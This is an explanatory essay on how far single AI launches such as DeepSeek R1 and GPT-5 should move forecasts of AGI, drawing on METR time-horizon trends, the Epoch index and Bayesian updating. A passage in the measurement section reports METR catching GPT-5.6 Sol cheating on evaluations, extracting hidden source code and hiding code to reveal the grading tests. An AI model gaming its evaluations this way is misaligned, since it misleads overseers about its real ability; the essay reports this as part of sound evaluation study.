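# How much a single AI model launch should change beliefs about when AGI will arrive

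## The two launches of 2025 and the beliefs they changed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but governments, investors and AI companies have to plan around some guess, which they revise as evidence comes in. Much of that evidence accumulates gradually, through tests that researchers repeat on successive models. Newspapers and officials mostly notice the evidence that comes with a launch, when a company releases a new model to the public, announces its price and makes claims about what it can do. Two launches in 2025 changed how people in Washington talked about AI. After the first, in January, many concluded that China had caught up with the United States, and after the second, in August, many concluded that progress had stalled.

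### From "Sputnik moment" to plateau

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1", an American reasoning model, and the company let anyone download R1, change it and build a business on it. Alarm built over the next week. DeepSeek's free app climbed to the top of the App Store, and on 26 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Hetzner (2025) wrote that R1 suggested China had caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it. American technology shares fell sharply on 27 January, and President Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries" (Meyer, 2025). R1 had not changed since its release, but many more people had heard of it.

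The comparison goes back to 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit. Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and did little except beep, but a rival had done something Americans had not. President Eisenhower warned in 1958 that a lasting gap would threaten American leadership and security, and the government founded NASA soon afterwards. Calling a launch a Sputnik moment therefore usually means claiming that a rival is ahead and that the country should respond with a national effort. Rampell (2025), in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, emphasized the response, arguing that fear of falling behind had produced a crash program, a moon landing in 1969 and decades of American dominance in science. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the think tank RUSI, was more skeptical of the parallel and found little evidence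 that China was outcompeting the United States in advanced AI. R1 supports that skepticism because, unlike Sputnik, it only equaled, by DeepSeek's own account, what an American company already had on the market.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August. In *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), it called the model its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet", and elsewhere described it as a significant step toward AGI. The name also raised expectations, because GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been an obvious jump over the previous model. Many users found GPT-5 merely good. Four days later, an academic writing in the University of Edinburgh's *GPT-5* suggested that the release might amount to an admission that language models had little room left to improve. Newport's *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* offered the explanation that the earlier leaps came from training larger models on more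 text, that this method had begun to yield less, and that companies had turned to refining the models they already had.

Officials drew conclusions too. On 9 August David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that "Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reported that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Transformer, an AI policy newsletter whose main funder also pays for work on catastrophic risk, took the opposite view of the launch. Its *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* warned that policymakers would accept the story of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI.

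The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *GPT-5*, called August a "Reverse DeepSeek Moment". He argued that a viral app, a new style and a misleading story about cost had made an ordinary good model look like a breakthrough in January, and that a clumsy rollout and an inflated name then made another good model look like a failure. He also relayed Dave Kasten's remark that people in Washington who barely used AI kept asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. That remark is one person's account of some conversations, and Mowshowitz was arguing as someone who thinks AGI is probably coming and wants to keep export controls on chips. The parallel is still worth taking seriously because, if people misread both launches, they did so in opposite directions, and a general lean toward alarm or complacency would not explain both mistakes.

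### What a timeline is

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when AGI, or another named milestone, arrives. People usually quote only the median, the year by which the forecaster gives even odds of arrival. The median leaves out much of what a planner needs. Two forecasters can both have a median of 2035 while one gives AGI a 2% chance of arriving before 2030 and the other gives it 20%. An official deciding whether to prepare now should treat those as different forecasts.

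News can also change one part of the distribution and leave the rest almost unchanged. Suppose a forecaster has a median of 2035, with a 4% chance of AGI within the coming year and about 4% for each year around the median. After a poor launch, the forecaster halves the chance for the coming year. If the lost two percentage points are spread proportionally over all later dates, the median moves back by about three months. A newspaper headline could describe this same change as either "AGI next year is half as likely as I thought" or "my forecast slipped by three months".

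The arrival date also depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult. It divides these into ten equally weighted abilities and tests AI on tasks adapted from human intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. The paper deliberately excludes specialized economic know-how, so a system could meet its definition but not OpenAI's, or the reverse.

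*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, collects forecasts that show how much this matters. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to definition, since they take full automation to require economic deployment as well as ability, but they also list it among the effects of wording, and it is hard to say how much each contributes. On the forecasting platform Metaculus, where volunteers predict against fixed criteria, the forecast in early 2026 was about 2033, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI.

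Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when an ability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects the economy or security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### Four separate beliefs

Even with the definition fixed, the public debate about both launches mixed up four beliefs that can change independently. China could be a month behind when AGI is still thirty years away, or three years behind when AGI is close. AI could be improving fast and still have a long way to go. The two launches were not equally informative about these beliefs.

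| Belief | Evidence from R1 | Evidence from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| When AGI arrives | Indirect and slight: a cheaper route to an existing level of ability | Indirect: only through the pace of progress |
| How fast the best AI is improving now | Slight: R1 matched a model already on the market | Direct, but from one developer among several |
| How far China trails the United States | Direct: a strong Chinese model to set beside American ones | Slight: a new American model to measure China against |
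| Whether one developer could pull away from the rest | Some: a follower had come close to a leader's recent work | Some: a famous developer's new model had no commanding lead |

Both launches gave only indirect evidence about when AGI will arrive. People had to infer the date from something else, usually the pace of progress, and that extra step weakened the evidence.

According to Transformer, officials in the Biden administration had bundled three beliefs together before either launch. After ChatGPT appeared, they came to think that AGI was near, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever reached it first would gain lasting dominance. Transformer traces the policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips partly to these beliefs. Sacks rejected all three together in an August 2025 post, which *David Sacks is correct* (2025), on the blog Marginal Revolution, reprinted with approval.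 Sacks wrote that the doomers had predicted the leading model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models instead clustered around similar scores and kept overtaking one another. He also argued that models could not set their own goals and that people still had to prompt them heavily and check their output, so apocalyptic predictions of job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

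This is partly right, because clustered scores are good evidence that no developer had pulled away by August 2025. But they are poor evidence about when AGI will arrive, since five closely matched companies could all reach it in the same year. They are also weaker evidence than they seem against a future runaway lead. The usual argument for such a lead, which Sarma and colleagues describe from the work of the researcher Tom Davidson, is that AI will do more and more of the work of AI research, so each improvement will speed up the next. Someone who accepts this argument can still expect a close race until AI does a large share of that work. Sacks did allow that the situation could change.

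When R1 appeared, Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations said American companies were still ahead, but DeepSeek had managed to build on existing models, so the advantage of moving first might be limited (in Froman, 2025, *DeepSeek*). He was commenting on China's position and whether leads last, not on when AGI will arrive.

### The camps

American debate over AI policy divides roughly into four camps. National security hawks put competition with China first and want to deny it advanced chips. Accelerationists want light regulation and fast deployment, and in April 2025 UnHerd (2025) judged that they had the most power over the White House's AI policy. A third camp worries that misuse or loss of control of advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and wants testing and safeguards before release. AGI doubters, such as the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect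 slow and uneven change and warn against spending as though AGI were close.

These camps overlap. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warns of AI's dangers and also opposes selling chips to China. In Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), he described such sales as "mortgaging our future", while Krishnan proposed measuring American success by market share. Sacks is both an accelerationist and a doubter. The word "skeptic" is also ambiguous, because The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* applies it to religious and populist conservatives who fear what AI will do to workers, families and communities. They doubt that rapid AI is good for the country, and many of them could accept any timeline. The camps still disagreed in August 2026, when Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described a dispute among AI companies over whether safety comes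 from spreading powerful AI or from containing it.

An administration's beliefs about when AGI will arrive can affect how it spends a great deal of money. In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, published a week before GPT-5 came out, Webster (2025) argued that if AGI is imminent and the first country to build it gains a permanent advantage, the United States should go all out, and might even scrap its next fighter aircraft to pay for the effort. If AGI is decades off, it should put the money into ships and conventional weapons instead. Webster favored a middle course that leaves room to speed up or slow down.

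An official on that middle course has to decide what counts as a reason to change speed, and launches are an easy choice because they are frequent and widely publicized. Sarma and colleagues note that four leading developers released major models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly at the top of the rankings. R1 and GPT-5 belong to a long series of such launches, and people remember R1 for a stock market fall and GPT-5 for not living up to its name as much as for what the models could do. Policymakers may have overreacted to these two launches, giving them too much weight compared with the steady measurements, or underreacted to something real in one of them. They may also have changed their minds very little. Mowshowitz suspected this about GPT-5, because the administration had been treating the AI race as a contest for market share months before the model's release.

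## Setting an expectation from trend data before the launch

A launch is surprising only in comparison with what someone expected. If nobody wrote the expectation down, it is easy to invent one afterwards from the company's advertising, or from memory of how far the last famous model outdid the one before it. Recording the new model's expected score before the launch helps avoid this. The best guide to that score is trend data, meaning measurements of many models by the same method over time. Two especially useful series are the time horizons that the nonprofit METR measures and an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

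### How METR measures a time horizon

METR tests what AI models can do without human help. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed describing a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

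METR starts by timing people on a set of tasks. The original set had 170, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulator run many times faster takes eight hours. For most of the longer tasks, METR used professionals with about five years' experience and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for beating the others' times. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks without a usable timing, researchers estimated the length.

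Models then attempt each task about eight times, with the same tools the people had, and a program scores the attempts. METR counts each as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve common in exam scoring, to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs, h is the model's horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the probability of success is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equals the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* the average β is roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 halvings shorter than the 50% horizon, or about a fifth as long. The ratio varies by model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025,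 the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, or about a quarter as long.

A model with a 50% success rate can succeed every time on some tasks and never on others. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The task times are also for people new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer.

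### Seven months, four months, 3.6 months

A straight line on a chart of horizons against release dates, with horizons on a logarithmic scale, means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to models from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the horizon doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. In exploratory work, they also found a doubling time of about three months for models from 2024 alone, but they had too few of those models to rely on that estimate.

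In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, dropped 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also changed its testing software, which made little difference, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models. The doubling time of about four months that people quote from this version applies to models released since 2023.

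| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times of "seven months" and "four months" cover different periods. The estimate for the whole period since 2019 did not change between the two versions of METR's task set, although METR carried over the old scores of the three oldest models without retesting them. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell by a fifth. Retesting lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend steeper, even though the models were the same. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The two task sets share 155 tasks, according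 to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), so neither is an independent check on the other.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next update on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that the update included tasks far longer than those in the original set, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, just inside the interval of 107 to 161 days METR gave in January for models since 2023. The update is good evidence that the fast pace continued in 2026, but weak evidence that it quickened.

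### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are mostly programming, and AI companies work especially hard on programming, so a faster trend there might not extend to other areas. The Epoch Capabilities Index is a broader check. It uses item response theory, the statistical method behind many standardized exams, to estimate the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together. If two models have taken different tests, Epoch can compare the tests' difficulty using the results of other models that took both. This puts old and new models on one scale, even when no single test is both easy enough for the old ones and hard enough for the new ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that the index is harder to interpret than a time horizon. Someone who has never seen the chart can understand a horizon of two hours, but not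 an index score.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay prompted by METR's January update, used the index as a check and found that progress on it had also become roughly twice as fast in early 2024. This makes it less likely that the faster trend comes only from METR's choice of tasks. But both series consist of tests, which companies can train for. The essay argued that at least one of three things had to be true: models could exhaust the benchmarks without reaching AGI, the fast pace was temporary, or AGI was on track for the late 2020s. It predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, because recent gains had come from rapidly growing spending on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which could not keep multiplying. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far, and a METR study of Anthropic found faster progress there, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress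 Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR also estimated horizons for other kinds of work, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. On science questions, math contests and programming, the leading models had horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, which were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates, while the self-driving horizon took about 20 months to double. METR considered each of these estimates noisy, since it often had to guess how long the tasks take people. The differences still matter if AGI is defined as covering most or all cognitive work, because its arrival date may then depend on the skills that improve last.

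### Weak points in the measurements

A forecaster judging a launch has to compare one new score with the trend, and individual scores are much less reliable than the trend. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the confidence interval for its time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

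The doubling time is steadier because the models' horizon estimates share many of the same errors. If METR picks easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the whole trend line shifts upward with little change in slope. For the same reason, comparing two models on the same tasks is safer than taking either horizon at face value.

The strongest models have the widest intervals, because METR has few tasks that they fail. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the times for the rest. *How to game the METR plot* counted just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity and machine learning exercises, which companies had commercial reasons to train for. By May 2026 the best models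 solved nearly all of the benchmark, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The longer tasks in the November update raise that limit.

Models can also succeed by cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. METR found that the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them as successes rewards cheating, but counting them all as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

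Some models have no score. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and in May 2026 its results page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without time horizons. If the missing model is the best one, progress looks slower than it was. Scores can also come too late to inform public debate. METR's log dates its entry for DeepSeek R1 to 6 March 2025, more than six weeks after the launch. METR first published the time-horizon trend that same month, so nobody could have used it to calm the markets in January.

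A more serious doubt is whether progress on tasks that a program can score extends to work that needs judgment. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was novel or required real-time coordination. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The models' success rate fell by about eight percentage points for each additional point of messiness. But models had improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the cleaner half.

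For its November update, METR tested judgment more directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations and score philosophical arguments. The models scored arguments less well than people did. On the design task, Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two results are hard to reconcile, though models may be getting better at the work without yet producing anything METR would use. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar shortfall after giving six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

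This gap's effect on timelines depends on whether it is growing, which the available evidence doesn't settle. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's trend and Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A gap of 33 times is about five doublings, or about 18 months at the November pace. If the gap stays constant, real work trails the benchmark by that amount, and the trend remains a good guide to the speed of progress. If it is widening, as Naam argued, the benchmark trend overstates how fast AGI is approaching. The messiness scores point toward a constant gap, but they come from fairly tidy tasks and older models. Naam's evidence of widening is recent, but it covers only June to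 October 2026 and compares real work with extrapolated horizons rather than measured ones.

### Equal multiples, unequal difficulty

Each doubling of a model's time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let that relationship vary with task length, and estimated each task's difficulty partly from which models had solved it. They found that tasks of about 30 minutes were only slightly harder for AI than tasks of about two minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Their curve predicted held-out results better than METR's on all 12 measures.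 Most of the improvement in prediction came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era.

Even so, Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's trend is exponential. They also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's line therefore seems to track relative ability well even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. The mismatch between task length and difficulty matters more for forecasts beyond the tasks already measured. Tasks that take people weeks could turn out to be unusually easy or unusually hard for their length, and a forecaster who sees a horizon triple in that range will not know whether the model improved a lot or reached another range where longer tasks are not much harder.

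### Ahead of which line?

Suppose the best model today has a 50% horizon of two hours and a new one comes out in six months. The horizon a forecaster should expect from the new model depends on which of METR's trends they extend.

| Trend | Doubling time | Expected horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, models since 2019 | 212 days | 3 hours 38 minutes |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 5 hours 15 minutes |
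| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 8 hours 17 minutes |

If the new model scores five hours, it will be well above the oldest trend, close to the 2023 trend, and far below the 2024 trend. Three commentators who agree on all the measurements could therefore call it a breakthrough, a routine release or a disappointment, depending on which trend they use.

People disagreed about GPT-5 in much this way. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, by ryan_greenblatt (2025), estimated that progress in 2025 was faster than the long-run trend, with horizons doubling about every 135 days rather than every 210. But GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes fell short of the eight hours he had seen reasonable arguments for expecting by then. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), by tdo, compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario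 of accelerating progress. That curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, and the commenter took the result as strong evidence against the scenario.

Whether a model is above the trend can also depend on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.6 was above the previous trend at a 50% success rate, but a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that at 80% it was roughly on the straight line through two earlier OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.2.

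The trend depends on the start date, and every choice has a drawback. A long series averages out flukes but includes years when companies trained their models differently, while a short one reflects current methods but can be skewed by a couple of lucky scores. For the next launch, the trend since 2023 is probably the best default, because it rests on more models than the trend since 2024 and the pace has held up. A forecast for the 2030s should give more weight to the slower trend, because the spending behind the recent pace may not keep growing.

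Forecasters have to make this choice before they see the score. A usable forecast names the measure, the version of the tasks, the success rate and the start date, and gives a range as well as a central figure. In the example, the central figure would be 5 hours 15 minutes. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which ran from 170 to 729 minutes around an estimate of 320, is a reasonable guide for the range. The same proportions give a range from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 12 hours. Testing the old and new models on the same tasks would narrow the range somewhat, but all three expectations in the table fall well inside it, so one model's score will rarely show which trend is right.

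## Calculating how far one result should move a forecast

A score that fits several trends is still stronger evidence for some than for others, and a forecaster can use probability theory to calculate how much stronger. The calculation requires knowing how likely each trend seemed before the launch, what score each one predicted, and how far scores usually fall from predictions. For GPT-5, it moves the forecast by a few percentage points of probability, or several weeks in the expected date.

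### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the size of a rational change of mind. It is simplest with odds. A 50% chance is odds of 1 to 1, and a 90% chance is odds of 9 to 1. After a new result:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that AI is still improving at its recent pace and 10% confident that it has stalled. The forecaster thinks an upcoming major model has a 90% chance of scoring close to the trend if progress is continuing. If progress has stalled, the model still has a 30% chance, through luck or because the company trained it for the test. The model then scores close to the trend. The Bayes factor is 90/30, or 3, so the odds that progress is continuing rise from 9:1 to 27:1, and the probability rises from 90% to about 96%. The forecast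 should move only this little because the forecaster already expected the result.

This is partly because a belief at 90% has little room to rise, and partly because a stall could also have produced a good score. If the forecaster had thought a good score had only a 1% chance under a stall, the same unsurprising result would have multiplied the odds against a stall by 90. A result is informative when it is more probable under one hypothesis than another. Even a launch that surprises everyone leaves the odds unchanged if it was equally improbable under each hypothesis.

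A score well below the trend, by contrast, would have lowered the forecaster's probability that progress was continuing from 90% to 56%. Such a score had a 10% chance if progress was continuing and a 70% chance if it had stalled, so it would have divided the odds by seven, from 9 to 1 to 9 to 7.

### Conservation of expected evidence

The forecaster can work out both outcomes before the launch, along with the chance of each. The chance of a score near the trend is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%, which leaves 16% for a poor one. Weighting the two later beliefs by these chances gives:

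0.84 × 96.4% + 0.16 × 56.3% = 90%

The average is exactly the belief the forecaster started with. This is true for any numbers. If H is the hypothesis and E the good result, then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E)

because the two terms on the right are the chance that H is true and E happens and the chance that H is true and E does not. Together they cover every case in which H is true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, called this principle *Conservation of Expected Evidence* in an essay of that title. Statisticians know it as the law of total expectation.

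One consequence is that nobody can rationally expect new evidence to move their forecast in a particular direction on average. If an official expects the next launch to move their estimated AGI date earlier, averaging over everything the launch might show, they already have grounds to think AGI is closer and should revise the estimate today.

A result can count as evidence for a belief only if a different result would have counted against it. Yudkowsky's example is Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. They treated a bad life as proof of a woman's guilt, but also a good life, since witches take care to seem virtuous. Someone who reads a strong AI launch as proof that AGI is near, and a weak launch as proof that the companies are hiding their best models, is reasoning the same way. So is a skeptic who explains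 every high score as training for the test and every low one as a plateau. Companies do sometimes hold models back, and they do train for tests. But a skeptic who treats high scores as almost no evidence can treat low scores as strong evidence only if low scores are rare, because the possible changes in belief, weighted by their probabilities, must average to zero.

Someone can also keep a belief despite some evidence against it. *Update Yourself Incrementally*, another essay by Yudkowsky, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. Anyone who believes this should expect a tail about once in 20 throws and become slightly less confident when one comes, without needing to explain it away. The same goes for someone who believes in a fast trend and sees a launch fall short of it.

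### When steady drift is rational

Forecasts of AGI often move slowly in one direction for months. This can be consistent with the rule, even when the next change looks predictable, because the rule fixes only the average of the later beliefs. In the example above, the forecast had an 84% chance of rising by six points and a 16% chance of falling by 34. A forecast with those odds will rise a little after most launches, and the occasional large fall will balance the small rises.

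Forecasts that something will happen by a fixed date tend to fall as time passes without it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 4% chance of arriving in any given year if it has not already arrived. The chance of AGI within five years is then 18.5%. If a year passes without it, four years remain and the chance falls to 15.1%. At the start, the forecaster saw a 96% chance of this small drop and a 4% chance of a jump to 100%. Weighted by those probabilities, the two outcomes average 18.5%.

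The rule also applies to averages, not to the medians that people usually quote for AGI. With a constant 4% chance per year, the median arrival date is always about 17 years away. Each year without AGI therefore moves the median one year later, and a forecaster who said 2042 in 2025 and 2043 in 2026 may have made no mistake.

Skewed possibilities can explain a lot of drift in a forecast, so a forecaster could easily blame them for drift that comes from learning too slowly. A single forecast isn't enough to tell the two causes apart, but forecasts on many questions are, because events to which a good forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen about 80% of the time.

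### The example in full: from o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 113 days later, on 7 August. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. At the time, METR estimated this at 92 minutes for o3 and, on its results page, 137 minutes for GPT-5.

A forecaster might, for example, be evenly divided between two trends, METR's original 212-day doubling time and a faster one of 120 days. The faster figure is in the middle of a range from METR's first report. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that report noted, based on six models, that the horizon might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024.

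| | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 212 days | 120 days |
| Doublings expected in 113 days | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Predicted horizon for GPT-5 | 133 minutes | 177 minutes |
| Surprise (actual minus predicted) | +0.04 doublings | −0.37 doublings |

This calculation measures surprise in doublings because errors in time horizon estimates are multiplicative. It is more natural to describe an estimate as up to twice too high than as up to an hour too high, because an hour is a much larger error for a weak model than for a strong one.

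GPT-5 landed almost exactly on the slower trend. How much this favors that trend depends on how often a model on the faster trend would have fallen short by 0.37 doublings. If errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the Bayes factor in favor of the slower trend is

e^((0.37² − 0.04²) / 2s²)

With a typical error of half a doubling (s = 0.5), the factor is about 1.3. The odds move from 1:1 to 1.3:1 in favor of the slower trend, and its probability rises from 50% to a little under 57%. The faster trend's prediction was wrong by less than one typical error, which is common.

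To turn this into a date, the forecaster needs a milestone. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a later version of METR's original paper, used a horizon of 167 hours, roughly a month of working time, partly because new employees often start to justify their pay after about a month. The paper also drew on researcher Richard Ngo's argument that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for each task would surpass humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Ngo meant tasks of every kind, but METR's horizon covers only software and research, so reaching 167 hours would not by itself be AGI.

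Going from 137 minutes to 167 hours is a 73-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. That takes 3.6 years on the slower trend, until March 2029, and 2.0 years on the faster one, until August 2027. At even odds, the average of the two dates is the end of May 2028. With 57% on the slower trend and 43% on the faster one, it is early July 2028. GPT-5's score therefore delayed the expected date by about five weeks.

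The forecaster does not expect the milestone in July 2028 itself, because the two trends point to 2027 and 2029. For a planner, it is more useful to know that the chance of reaching the milestone in 2027 fell from 50% to 43%. A fuller calculation would also restart both trends from GPT-5's score instead of o3's, which would add at most two and a half weeks. Adding the full amount would treat GPT-5's score of 137 minutes as exact, which contradicts the assumption that scores are noisy.

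If the error is only a quarter of a doubling, the same score is stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 2.9. The probability of the slower trend rises to 74%, and the expected date moves four to five months later, to mid-October 2028. Halving the error quadruples the exponent in the formula, so the answer depends heavily on the size of the error, which forecasters rarely write down.

Many people who were disappointed by GPT-5 had a third hypothesis, that progress had stopped. A complete stall would predict another 92 minutes, and GPT-5 beat that by 0.57 doublings. With an error of half a doubling, the score favored the slower trend over a stall by about 1.9 to 1, and the faster trend over a stall by about 1.5 to 1. Anyone who took this score as evidence for a stall over the faster trend updated in the wrong direction.

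### Checking the error against METR's intervals

METR publishes a 95% confidence interval with each score, so forecasters do not have to guess the error. METR's January 2026 table lists the original measurements with slightly different central figures: 94 minutes for o3 (interval 48 to 165) and 138 minutes for GPT-5 (68 to 281). These intervals span 1.8 and 2.0 doublings, respectively. A 95% interval is about four standard deviations wide, so each score has a standard error of about half a doubling.

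But the example compares two scores, and both have errors. If the errors were independent, the error in the comparison would be about 0.7 doublings, and the Bayes factor would be only 1.15.

The errors in two models' scores are correlated, because an easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon. This shared error cancels when the models are compared, and the higher the correlation, the more of the error cancels. An error of half a doubling in the comparison implies a correlation of about 0.5, and an error of a quarter of a doubling implies nearly 0.9.

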